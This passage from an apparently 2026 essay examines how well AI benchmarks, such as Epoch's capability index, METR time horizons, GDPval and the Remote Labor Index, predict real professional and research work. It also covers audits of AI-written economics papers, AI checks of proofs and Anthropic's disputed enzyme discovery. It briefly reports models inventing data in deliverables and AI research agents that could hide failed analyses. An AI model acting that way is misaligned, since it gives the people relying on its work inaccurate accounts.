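expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

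On Epoch AI's capability scale, a model should score 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals the model's capability. Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In September 2026, it scored GPT-6 Astra, the leading model at the time, at 167.

The index's designers built it to measure one dimension, so a highly specialised model can score low despite being excellent in its own field. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic research on AI capabilities, notes that Epoch uses each model's best result on each benchmark, whatever the setting. One result may come from a slow, expensive mode and another from a fast, cheap one, so a company that uses only the cheap mode may get a weaker model than the index suggests.

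### A leaderboard that includes paid work

*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) examines whether tests of economic work measure anything that other tests miss. It uses scores that the company Artificial Analysis had published by 6 July 2026, before the release of GPT-6 Astra. The scores cover 421 configurations on twelve tests, counting one model at two effort settings as two configurations. The main results are based on the 96 configurations with scores on all twelve tests.

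Zhu classed four tests as economic. GDPval contains professional tasks, Terminal-Bench involves work on a computer's command line, and in the other two an agent deals with simulated customers. Scores on every pair of the twelve tests were positively correlated, with an average rank correlation of 0.79. When Zhu extracted three factors, the first accounted for 74.5% of the shared variance. Only one factor was large enough to keep under a rule he had chosen in advance, which compares the factors with those found in random data. The analysis therefore did not find a separate ability behind the economic tests.

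He also tried to predict each economic score from the other eleven tests, using models he had not used to fit the formula. A simple average of the eleven explained 77% of the variance. Three factors explained 81%, but this advantage disappeared when he used methods based on decision trees. The average is already a useful guide for a company choosing among models.

Zhu's analysis is a less useful guide to the value of mathematical ability, because none of the twelve tests is purely mathematical. The eleven predictors for each economic test also included the other three economic tests, so the analysis predicted practical scores partly from other practical scores. Zhu says withholding all four at once would be a stricter check, but he did not run it.

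The test closest to mathematics in Zhu's data is CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems. After adjusting for release dates, Zhu examined a three-factor solution, in which CritPt depended almost entirely on one factor (a loading of 0.99) and GDPval mainly on another (0.84). The two factors had a correlation of 0.67. These figures imply a correlation of about 0.6 between the two tests, so the physics score would account for roughly 40% of the differences in GDPval scores. The estimate is rough because Zhu's own rule did not justify three factors and most models scored close to zero on CritPt.

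Tests that resemble the work may better predict how well models do it. Zhu cites a study of ten models by Wan and colleagues, who built tests for particular occupations and compared them with general tests as predictors of GDPval scores. In most comparisons, the occupational tests predicted the scores at least as well as the general ones. Zhu's data also included individual exceptions, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which did noticeably worse on GDPval than its other scores predicted.

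### Shared release dates and full marks

Models' scores on two tests can be strongly correlated even if no skill carries over between them. For example, ten old models might score around 10% on both a mathematics test and an office test, while ten new ones score around 95% on both. If the two scores are unrelated within each group and vary by about 5 points, the correlation across all twenty models is still 0.99, because the new models beat the old ones on both tests. The correlation would be just as high if developers had trained the new models separately for each test.

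Real data contain a milder version of this problem. Epoch AI's results for one series of software tests run from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025. Models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. In Zhu's data, a model's release date and size alone explained 46% of the variance in the economic scores.

Zhu tried to remove this effect by subtracting the trend over time from every score. The first factor's share of the common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The fall is uncertain, with a 95% interval from a rise of about 5 points to a drop of about 33. Kearns, whose method Zhu adapted, had adjusted for model size on an older leaderboard, which lowered the average correlation between tests from 0.64 to 0.48. Much of the agreement between tests remained in both cases, but this does not show transfer, because models released in the same month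 can still differ in budget and data. Adjusting for time may also remove real transfer, since newer models could be better at office work partly because they are better at mathematics.

In the example of twenty models, the ten new ones have also nearly saturated both tests, scoring close to the maximum. Differences among them are then mostly noise, so a correlation of 0.99 doesn't help a buyer choose between them. Saturation is common, and Zhu cites a review by Akhtar and colleagues in which nearly half of sixty benchmarks were saturated. Very hard tests have the opposite problem, which is that few models have yet done well on them. Ho and colleagues warn that, for this reason, they have probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks.

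The answer also depends on the scale used for scores. Under the formula for Epoch's index, an improvement that raises one score from 30% to 70% would raise another with the same slope from 99% to only 99.8%. Someone comparing percentages could conclude that the improvement had not carried over to the second test, even though it came entirely from general ability. In the factor analysis, the first factor's share rose from 74.5% to 94.5% when Zhu replaced the scores with ranks, so a statement such as "three quarters of ability is general" depends heavily on the scale.

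### Why Claude differed from other models

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used principal component analysis to look for patterns that a single score would miss. The method finds the weighted sums of scores, called components, that account for the most variance. The first component accounted for about half the variance. Its weights were all positive and fairly similar, such as 0.28 for a mock version of the AIME mathematics competition, 0.23 for a software test and 0.30 for graduate-level science questions.

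The second component was barely distinguishable from noise, but it had a recognisable pattern. Its weights were positive for The Agent Company, which simulates office work, and for computer-use tests, and negative for video understanding and FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. It was named "Claudiness" because the five models that ranked highest on it were all versions of Claude. Compared with other models of the same general ability, these models were better at acting as agents and worse at advanced mathematics.

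This is the closest Epoch's data come to separating mathematics from practical work, but the separation is not clean. GPT-5 ranked lowest on the component, and GPT-4o-mini, a small model that was never strong in mathematics, ranked second lowest. Many models had also not taken every test, so Epoch filled the gaps with scores from the five most similar models, which may have made the data look more orderly than they were.

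Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the large first component of benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs tasks that look unrelated, and improving it makes a model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers work on each one. The scores would look much the same in either world. Robin Hanson has raised a similar question about how many dimensions intelligence has.

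Epoch treats Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's focus on coding agents had not made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. It considers developers' spending on industry-specific training data stronger evidence, though they might spend this money even if skills also transferred well. The Riemann proof does not settle the question, because outsiders cannot tell whether Claude's clear improvement in mathematics by November 2026 came from special training or from a general improvement. In a contingent world, progress could still be broad, but developers would have to keep paying for each new skill.

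### How long a task a model can finish

METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents, uses a measure that is easier to compare across fields, called the 50% time horizon. It is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR estimated time horizons from nine existing benchmarks.

| Field | 50% time horizon | Time to double |
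|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics, science questions and software | About 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer through its screen or web pages | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla's self-driving system | Measured differently | About 20 months |
| Questions about videos | No meaningful estimate, since longer videos were not much harder | None |

If a model can complete 100-minute tasks in mathematics and software, a horizon 40 to 100 times shorter in computer use means tasks of one to two and a half minutes. If that horizon doubles every four months, it will take about two years to reach 100 minutes. A high mathematics score in 2025 was therefore a poor guide to how much computer work a model could do, even though both abilities were improving quickly. Some of the obstacles had little to do with reasoning. On OSWorld, a computer-use test, inaccurate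 mouse clicks accounted for 75% of the failures examined.

Many of the estimates are rough. For the mock AIME, a METR researcher who had taken the exam several times estimated how long each question should take. Where only an overall score was available, METR had to assume how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. The benchmarks also cover a narrow range of fields. METR points out that management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, depend on skills that these benchmarks mostly leave out.

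The comparison across fields dates from July 2025, so it includes none of the models behind the 2026 proofs. METR (2026) continued its series for software tasks with an updated set of tasks and again found that the horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page METR updates with new models, listed an estimate of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the series can no longer separate the strongest models. METR also warns that an eight-hour horizon is closer to what a new hire can do in a day than to what an experienced employee can.

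### Messier tasks

A further limitation of the software tasks was that a computer could score all of them automatically, unlike most real work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) examined this limitation directly. It listed 16 features that make real tasks messier, including a limited resource that cannot be replaced, a mistake that cannot be undone, a changing environment and the need to coordinate with others in real time. Two contractors and a researcher then counted how many of these features each task had.

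The tasks had an average of 3.2 out of 16 messiness features, and none had more than 8. The researchers thought that writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15. Each additional feature lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points among tasks of the same length. Messiness accounted for about a quarter of the differences in success that length did not explain. It would be wrong to apply the 8-point estimate to much messier work. It implies that the success rate on a task with 12 features would be about 70 points lower than on the average task, but the data include no tasks that messy.

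Kwa and colleagues also read records of the agents' attempts. Agents did badly when they could not easily check an answer, for example when they had to work out a hidden function and each query used up part of a fixed allowance. They often failed to look for information too. In one task, the instructions mentioned a file explaining how to use a piece of software, but agents usually guessed the commands and opened the file only after an error.

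Another comparison used small jobs from METR's own software projects. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, and the contractors' times predicted the models' results better than the maintainers' times did. The job the maintainers found easiest, adding simple comments to ten files, took them less than five minutes, but the models failed it in all 30 attempts. The models had strong knowledge of the programming tools but struggled with the project's wider context, a kind of local knowledge that a mathematics test does not require.

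The models did worse on messier tasks but improved on them just as fast. On tasks that take a person less than an hour, success rose by about 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier and the tidier half. This is some of the best evidence that progress was not limited to tidy problems. But even the messier half was tidier than most jobs. Equal gains in percentage points are also hard to interpret, since a rise from 10% to 50% multiplies the odds of success by nine, while a rise from 40% to 80% multiplies them by six.

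### A constant penalty or slower progress

Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak argues in *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (Windows on Theory, 2025) that models perform worse on real work than on benchmarks, a gap he calls a "messiness tax." He is sure that the gap is large but not convinced that it slows progress. It may only multiply a model's time horizon, the length of task it can handle, by a constant below one. If the constant were 1/16, a model with a 16-hour horizon on benchmarks could handle one hour of real work, and horizons on real work would always be four doublings behind those on benchmarks.

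Whether the penalty is constant matters more than its size. Kwa and colleagues give an example that starts from a horizon of 39 minutes, that of OpenAI's o1. Reaching one month of work, or 167 hours, takes about eight doublings, which is 4.8 years at one doubling every 218 days. Halving every horizon would add only one more doubling, or 0.6 years. If each doubling took twice as long, reaching one month would take another 4.8 years.

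Barak cites the rapid growth in AI use as a sign that AI's abilities extend beyond the laboratory, but admits that there have been few field experiments and that their results are mixed. Models also improved in parallel on messier and tidier tasks, which supports the view that messiness imposes a constant penalty, at least over the narrow range that the researchers tested. But the raters chose task features that they expected to be difficult for the models of the time, so those features may not capture what is difficult for later models.

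A few months before Barak's post, METR said it did not know whether the gap between benchmarks and real tasks was a constant factor or a difference in the speed of progress. It also suspected that researchers tend to create benchmarks in fields where progress is about to happen, which would make benchmarks overstate progress elsewhere. Driving was the only field in its comparison that did not rely on a benchmark, and progress there was by far the slowest. Driving differs from office work in too many ways for this to refute Barak, but it is a reason not to assume that every kind of practical work will improve as fast as mathematics.

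## Research that depends on data or experiments

AI systems that write proofs also estimate the effects of government policies, search genomes and run machine-learning experiments. Such research resembles mathematics more than most jobs do, because in both a model works for hours or days on an open question and writes up the result. But no program can certify an empirical paper the way Lean certifies a proof.

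### A thousand economics papers

Autonomous Policy Evaluation (APE), a project led by the economist David Yanagizawa-Drott at the University of Zurich, has produced many AI-written empirical papers. Social Catalyst Lab's *Project APE* describes how Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, proposes a question, downloads public data, writes and runs the statistical code, drafts a paper and revises it after criticism. Eleven models from seven developers rank the ideas, review the drafts and check the code, and no model judges its own work.

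An Economist article reprinted by Hindustan Times gives two examples of the papers' findings: that Switzerland's ban on second homes substantially lowered investment in construction, and that Egypt's 2016 currency depreciation affected makers of consumer goods more than makers of capital goods. Yanagizawa-Drott and his colleague Olaf Willner then used an AI verifier to check 1,000 of the papers. It found errors in all of them and at least one severe error in 842. Some of the severe errors invalidated a paper's main result.

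For a rough comparison with human economists, The Economist worked with Refine, a company that uses AI to check research papers.

| | AI-written papers | Papers by economists |
|---|---|---|
| Number checked | 1,000 | 100 |
| Where they came from | APE's automated process | A random sample of those accepted by the top five journals in the first nine months of 2026 |
| Checker | An AI verifier | Several AI models, and a person who looked over the serious errors |
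| Share with a severe or grave error | 84% | About 10% |

The Economist warns that the two checks are not directly comparable. The economists' papers had already passed peer review, which is meant to remove bad papers and improve the rest, so a fairer comparison would use economists' first drafts. A person also reviewed the serious errors in the published papers and could dismiss false alarms, and the two teams may have defined serious errors differently. Every AI paper contained errors, but this means little by itself because Refine flagged 4,158 issues in the 100 published papers, an average of about 42 per paper.

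False alarms alone probably don't explain the gap. Suppose the verifier flagged every APE paper with a severe error, but also half of those without one. About 684 of the 842 papers it flagged would then have a real severe error, and the share of APE papers with a severe error would still be far above one in ten. Peer review could explain more of the difference, but neither check measured its effect.

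To test how many errors AI checkers miss, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers (*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*). The best system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all of them together caught 93. The seven errors that no system caught were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. He did not count false alarms. *Auditing Optimization Papers with Agentic AI* describes AI audits of 50 papers on mathematical optimisation, but does not establish how often the audits are right or how many errors they miss.

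An empirical paper can mislead by leaving out the analyses that failed. Suppose a policy has no effect and each way of analysing the data has a 5% chance of showing one by accident. If the analyses were independent, an agent that tried 100 of them would find at least one apparent effect 99.4% of the time. Analyses of the same data overlap, so the real figure is lower. But without a verifier to reject the bad analyses, extra attempts still produce more false findings unless someone accounts for them. The Economist reports that Nic Fishman of Harvard and Gabriel Sekeres of Cornell calculated how many extra checks a reader would need to guard against this, and got 50 for a human author and 7,000 for an AI agent.

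Another study that The Economist mentions compared APE papers with published ones and found that they differed mostly in their ideas, not their execution. That is hard to reconcile with severe errors in 842 papers, unless readers of the finished papers would not notice the errors, as might happen with faulty data. *Following the Crowd* (Zampa, 2026) tests whether AI agents do better on topics that economists have already studied heavily. An AI referee graded 981 papers by AI and 41 by people. The AI papers did better in heavily studied fields, while the quality of the human papers did not depend on the size of the literature. With only 41 human papers, a modest difference would have been hard to detect, but the result resembles the earlier finding by Cheng and colleagues that training brings out skills already common in a model's pretraining text.

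Agents do better when someone else has chosen the question and the method. Benjamin Kohler of ETH Zürich and colleagues gave AI the raw data from 48 social-science papers and a description of each method, according to The Economist. When the AI's results differed from the published ones, the error was in the AI's work about as often as in the original, and with better models it was more often in the original. But in an experiment led by the economist Abel Brodeur, AI-led teams reproduced only 37% of the results they tried, substantially fewer than teams of people with or without AI help. The two studies differ too much in design to show a trend, and Brodeur describes 37% as a lower bound on what AI can do.

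### Checking a suspected error and finding one

In *Can AI Refute Economic Theory?* (2026), Alexis Akira Toda, an economist at Emory University, tested whether AI could find errors in economic theory, where papers contain proofs instead of data. He chose four published papers with errors that he had helped to identify or correct. He gave each paper to several models, usually asked whether a particular result was correct, and then challenged their answers.

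Toda's clearest example is a 1985 paper by Nobel laureate Jean Tirole about asset price bubbles. One step of a proof assumes that as the value of a certain asset shrinks towards zero, the interest rate approaches its usual long-run level. This does not follow, because the interest rate could instead rise without limit while the economy's capital shrinks to zero. Every model's first answer was that the result was correct. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash kept giving arguments for the proof through several challenges, until Toda uploaded the published correction. Claude Opus 4.8's answers acknowledged the gap after a few challenges, but its attempted counterexample broke one of the paper's assumptions.

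OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro did best. It first answered that the result was correct but the proof was not fully rigorous. After Toda pointed to the faulty step, it identified the problem, and after several more prompts it produced a valid counterexample with a complete proof. This differed from the counterexample Toda and a co-author had published. Toda had switched off the model's memory and web search, and the journal had published the correction only that month. But a working version had been online since July 2025, so it could have been in the model's training data.

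| Paper | Problem | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's first answer | Correction or critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tirole, 1985 | A false step about interest rates | The result is correct, the proof not fully rigorous | Online in 2025, in a journal in 2026 |
| Kocherlakota, 1992 | A false step about sequences | Found the error and gave a correct proof | 2023 |
| Miao and Wang, 2018 | Inconsistent use of the word "bubble" | No bubble by the standard definition | 2025 |
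| Stachurski and Toda, 2019 | A gap in a proof | Found key gaps | 2020 |

The faulty step in the Kocherlakota paper was the claim that a sequence that never settles down must keep making jumps of at least some fixed size. ChatGPT gave the counterexample sin(log(t + 1)), which keeps swinging between −1 and 1 but more and more slowly, so its jumps shrink towards zero. Toda thought ChatGPT's corrected proof was more elegant than his own.

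Toda concludes that AI makes it easier to check a suspected flaw but cannot reliably find one. The Tirole case supports this, but the other cases are less clear. ChatGPT found two of the errors from a single prompt, although Toda had told it which proposition to examine and the corrections were already public. Because he gave the models only flawed papers, his design also cannot measure false alarms, and a model that agrees with any persistent critic would have done well on all of them. ChatGPT's counterexamples are better evidence than its concessions because a reader can check them.

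Refine's tool was among those that missed the Tirole error. Its first report listed several issues that Toda considered minor, and the tool confirmed the gap only after further discussion. Refine's check of published papers may have missed similar errors, so the true share of papers with a grave error could be above one in ten.

The error in Tirole's proof was purely mathematical, so missing data cannot explain why the models endorsed it. The proof checker Lean would have rejected the faulty step if someone had translated the argument into it. Economists rarely translate their proofs this way, so a model reading an ordinary paper has to work out which of many plausible steps need checking. Even a proof that passed Lean's check would not show that Tirole's assumptions describe a real economy.

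### A known enzyme next to a repeated pattern

Anthropic presented its first result from biology on 23 September 2026. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) states that Claude discovered the system with only high-level direction from scientists. CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that researchers turned into a gene-editing tool. Biologists first noticed it as an unusual repeated sequence in bacterial DNA.

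According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, about 950 Claude agents spent 21 hours searching a DNA database for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. They found more than 200,000 genes for these enzymes and picked 20 for closer study. One agent noticed a series of repeats in viruses that infect bacteria, next to a gene for one of these enzymes and another gene of unknown function. Anthropic named the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases.

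Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, explain that an ordinary search could miss these repeats because it sorts sequences by features that researchers specify in advance and ignores any they did not think to include. A biologist reading the sequences might notice the repeats, but nobody can read billions of sequences. Records of Claude's work show that it examined the DNA directly and recognised the repeats, each about 200 letters long, as atypical.

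Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito* reports that a 2021 paper in the Journal of Virology had already described the enzyme in one of these viruses and the stretch of DNA beside it. Claude recognised the repeats in that stretch, connected them with the neighbouring gene and proposed that all three belong together. This resembles the recombination of known material in the unit distance proof.

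However, at least one group says it was already studying the same system. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, an expert at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had shared its research with Claude and that the new finding matched it. Mestre says he found the enzymes in 2022 and that his group identified the related RNA molecules more than a year before the announcement, according to The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*. The group used data from the same 2022 experiment that Anthropic says its AI found by itself. Mestre had uploaded drafts of his thesis and manuscripts to Claude and worries that Anthropic trained later models on them. Anthropic replied that it does not train Claude on users' conversations, that its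 biology team has no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART.

Outsiders cannot settle this dispute because they cannot inspect the training data. Mestre's account is a reason to suspect that his drafts reached the model, but it is not direct proof. If Claude never saw the drafts, two groups found the pattern independently. The Copenhagen work then makes the pattern more likely to be real, but Claude's discovery less impressive. If Claude did learn from the drafts, the case is weak evidence that AI can make such discoveries unaided.

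Anyone with the DNA sequence can check that the repeats exist, so that part of the claim is close to formal. Finding out whether the repeats do anything requires experiments. Anthropic's scientists prepared the samples and ran every experiment, and their first results indicate that the repeated region produces several distinct short RNAs. They don't yet know whether the enzyme is active, whether it uses those RNAs or how the virus benefits, so the only known resemblance to CRISPR so far is structural. In remarks that Anthropic released, Feng Zhang, one of CRISPR's pioneers, called the repeats intriguing and said they merited further study.

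### Designs that a laboratory can test

AI can make faster progress in biology when one laboratory test gives a clear answer. In another Anthropic project, Claude designed binders, which are proteins that attach to a chosen target molecule. Laboratory tests confirmed that 354 of 1,320 designs (27%) worked, according to Enterprise DNA (2026), which puts the usual rate at 10 to 15%. At least one design worked for 14 of the 15 targets. The one complete failure was unlikely to be bad luck, since there were 88 designs per target on average, so some targets are probably much harder than others.

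Adaptyv Bio's case study of the project describes three layers: a general model that plans the work, specialist programs that predict and design proteins, and an automated laboratory that measures the results. The success rate therefore reflects all three layers, not just Claude. Anthropic itself reported the rate, a limitation that The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders, and beat human experts* points out.

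The Next Web also describes a chemistry test in which Claude analysed measurements a laboratory had already made. Claude calculated a purity of 96.4%, against the laboratory's 96.33%, and finished its report within 25 minutes. It proposed the same confirmatory test the laboratory had run three days earlier. Claude handled real data well in this case, but people had prepared the sample, chosen the instruments and taken the measurements.

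Laboratory tests can verify protein binders, because a protein either attaches to its target or doesn't, and researchers can test many designs at once. A binder that works in a dish may still fail as a medicine, and finding that out takes much longer. ART has no comparable test because nobody yet knows what the system is supposed to do.

### AI research with and without a score

Research on AI lies between mathematics and biology. Its experiments run entirely on computers, and a program can score many of them, for example by measuring how fast a model trains. But someone still has to decide which experiments would answer a question.

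*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on research that depends on data or experiments. The tasks were the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were unpublished, so agents could not look up the answers. One question was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a table of data no longer resembles the data a model was built for. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, with $3,000 for its own use and separate funds for graphics processors. The original researchers then graded its papers as if reviewing them for a conference.

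They rejected both, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents had nevertheless done all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired failing computers, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote programs to reproduce every result. Before the test, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not fix.

The agents failed mainly at choosing and judging experiments. Their first ideas were similar to those of the original researchers, but they dropped the most ambitious ones after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data. In the personas project, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. In the other project, the agent found that a few of the model's internal signals failed to detect the change and concluded that none would. Lean would reject an argument of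 that form, but the agent's experiments had no equivalent check. Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

Each agent could send its draft to AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections that the human experts later considered most damaging. But the reviews mixed these objections with many minor points, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing the experiments. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable AI reviewer could help train better research agents. They could not tell whether theirs were reliable, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have reached the same verdicts.

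Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that AI had written what they were reading, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in nearly all the same ways on one of the papers, so these failures are unlikely to be specific to Claude. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test on more papers with newer models, which may do better.

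Some AI systems have also passed ordinary peer review. One of three manuscripts by a system called AI Scientist-v2 scored above the acceptance threshold for a 2025 workshop. Such successes are hard to interpret because developers, as in mathematics, don't have to report their failures, and because reviewers often disagree. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, they reached different decisions on about a quarter of them.

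Agents have done much better on problems where a score measures success. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which agents beat human experts at speeding up the training of a small language model and at using a weaker model to train a stronger one. The researchers do not know how much of the work at leading AI companies consists of such problems, which matters for the argument that AI will speed up its own development. If most progress comes from improving scores, agents could contribute a great deal without learning to choose good questions.

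### Choosing what to assume and measure

*Position: Assumption Search, Not Proof Search*, a paper for ICML 2026, suggests why AI's success in mathematics may not extend to theoretical economics, even though economists also prove theorems. It argues that finding the right assumptions is often harder than proving the theorems. The assumptions have to be coherent, capture something meaningful about the world and seem acceptable to other economists, and economists have only weak evidence of whether they have succeeded.

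Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Science in the Age of Algorithms*, extend a similar argument to other sciences. They call formal fields such as mathematics closed sciences. They call economics, biology, medicine and most of chemistry patchwork sciences, because researchers in these fields keep many partial theories and choose which to use in each case. An economist studying health insurance might assume that customers know more about their health than the insurer does, or that they misunderstand their policies. The two assumptions lead to different models, neither of which is obviously wrong.

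They describe the problem with a simple equation:

outcome = g(x, z)

Here x stands for everything researchers have measured, and z for everything relevant they have not. Suppose two patients are identical in x, but one recovers in three days and the other in seven because of an unmeasured gene. The best prediction from x is five days, which is wrong by two days for both. Better reasoning about x cannot reduce that error, but measuring the gene could remove it. Mullainathan and Rambachan cite Gregor Mendel, who advanced genetics by proposing that unseen factors caused the visible traits of plants, not by fitting the traits more closely.

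The choice of what to measure can also determine what a search finds. The blogger hegemon's example is the claim that democracies do not fight each other. A standard dataset counts a conflict as a war only above 1,000 battle deaths, so an AI searching it would find patterns in wars defined that way. Even a perfect search of the data would not show whether the threshold was sensible.

AI probably does worse at empirical research partly because there is no verifier for assumptions, and partly because it makes ordinary mistakes that nobody has checked. The lack of a verifier explains the rejected AI papers well, since the experts objected to the choice of data and experiments. It explains the APE audit less well, because a severe error could just as easily be a mistake in the code or the calculations. It also doesn't fully explain Toda's test, since the faulty steps in three of his four papers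 were mathematical.

Programs may sometimes be able to choose between theories, too. Mullainathan and Rambachan built one that looks for weaknesses in expected utility theory, the standard account of how people choose between risky options. It trains a model to predict people's choices from data, then searches for small sets of choices where the model's predictions differ sharply from the theory's. It rediscovered the Allais paradox, a famous counterexample from 1953, and found new ones. In experiments with real payments, people violated the theory in the new cases about as often as in the known ones. Mullainathan and Rambachan think that records of which theories worked in which settings could be used to train a program to choose between them. But choices between gambles are unusually easy to test, and such records would take years to collect for theories of recessions or slow diseases.

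## Tests built from paid professional work

Since 2025, several groups have built benchmarks from the work that professionals are paid to do, such as quotes, reports, designs and computer code. These tests are closer to economic value than a mathematics exam, because each task is a job that somebody has paid for or might pay for. But results differ widely between tests. In 2026, the best published score was 74% on one and 16% on another.

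### From an occupation to a graded task

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and real estate brokers, whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year. OpenAI chose them from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. In each sector, it picked the occupations with the largest total wages, leaving out those in which less than 60% of the work is digital.

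Professionals from those occupations, with 14 years of experience on average, then wrote the tasks. OpenAI accepted fewer than one applicant in ten. Each professional wrote a request based on their own work, attached any files needed and produced the finished document or other deliverable. Reviewers checked each task about five times. The full set has 1,320 tasks. OpenAI published 220 of them and used those for its main results.

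Grading is expensive because no program can tell whether a sales quote is any good. In GDPval, another professional from the same occupation reads the request and the files, then ranks two or more unlabelled deliverables, one of them by a person. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. OpenAI ran each model three times on each of the 220 tasks and had three people grade every result, for 1,980 comparisons per model. A model's score is the share of comparisons in which the expert rated its work as good as the professional's or better. Two experts agreed 71% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance, so individual verdicts are much less reliable than the averages.

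*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses finished jobs as its test. The researchers bought samples of past work from freelancers on the website Upwork, at an average price of $41. They collected 550 projects from 358 freelancers, then checked and cleaned them and added some from elsewhere to reach a final set of 240. Each project contains the client's brief, the input files and the work the professional delivered. The projects took people 28.9 hours on average, with a median of 11.5, and cost $633 on average.

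### A quote for medical equipment

*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) summarises a GDPval task in which the model acts as an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer. The model receives a spreadsheet of prices and a prospective client's request for a quote. It must use the web to find the World Health Organization standards that the quote must meet, and deliver an Excel file.

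The task requires careful reading, some searching, correct arithmetic and a tidy layout. All the necessary information is in the files or online. The model doesn't have to find out what the client can afford or whether the factory can deliver on time, and it gets no feedback on whether the client accepts.

Any of the common reasons for losing in GDPval could spoil a quote like this. Claude, Gemini and Grok models lost most often because they did not fully follow instructions. Gemini and Grok often failed to supply promised files or did not use the reference data, which here would be the price list. GPT-5 followed instructions better and lost mainly on formatting. All the models sometimes invented data or miscalculated. Other experts who reviewed GPT-5's losing work most often rated it acceptable but weaker than the professional's, and they rated about 29% of it bad or catastrophic.

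Claude Opus 4.1 had the best result in the first round, matching or beating the professional in 47.6% of comparisons. By February 2026, according to Brand and Burnham, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74%, with 60% wins and 14% ties. Artificial Analysis also runs the public tasks, but it uses an AI judge to compare models with each other, not with human work, so its results can't be used to update the 74% figure. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra needed 24 turns per task, against 60 for Claude Fable 5.1, which is a gain in efficiency but not necessarily in quality.

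A high score also saves less time than one might expect, because somebody has to check the work. Patwardhan and colleagues consider a professional who asks the model for a deliverable, reviews it and does the whole task by hand if it isn't good enough:

expected time = M + R + (1 − w) × H

Here M is the model's time, R the time for the review, H the time the professional needs alone, and w the chance that the model's work is good enough. For GPT-5, M was about 4.5 minutes, R was 109, H was 404 and w was 39%. The expected time is therefore 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. The model worked 90 times as fast as the professional, but using it makes the professional only 1.12 times as fast. Even if w were 100%, the review would limit the speedup to about 3.6 times. The estimate is crude, since it leaves out the consequences of disastrous mistakes and the time people spend reviewing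 each other's work. But it does show why a verifier like Lean, which checks proofs with little human effort, is valuable to a mathematician.

### Plans for an apartment

One public project in the Remote Labor Index is an interior design commission that took a freelancer 22 hours. The model receives a scanned floor plan with metric dimensions, a close-up of the bathroom plan, photographs of the bathroom and some extra measurements. The client wants three bathroom designs, with a wall-hung toilet in a set position, and six furniture layouts for the apartment.

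For each bathroom design, the AI must produce at least three realistic images, including one from above, along with a board of materials and the 3D model. For each furniture layout, it must draw a floor plan in feet and inches. It must then choose one layout and draw plans for its lighting, electrical outlets, floor finishes and toilet installation. Finally, it must trace the original plan to scale as an editable drawing. The files have to agree with each other, since a builder cannot use a lighting plan that puts a wall in a different place from the floor plan.

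In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, three newer models attempt this project. GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture of the bathroom, but made it with an image generator. Its actual 3D model was misshapen and had no surface materials. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 produced more accurate floor plans and more detailed models. Fable 5 did better than Opus 4.8, but even its work was not good enough for a client to accept.

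For each task, three evaluators compare the model's work with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept the model's version as the commissioned work. They must forgive small flaws in the model's version if the professional's has similar ones. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but found that a design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional.

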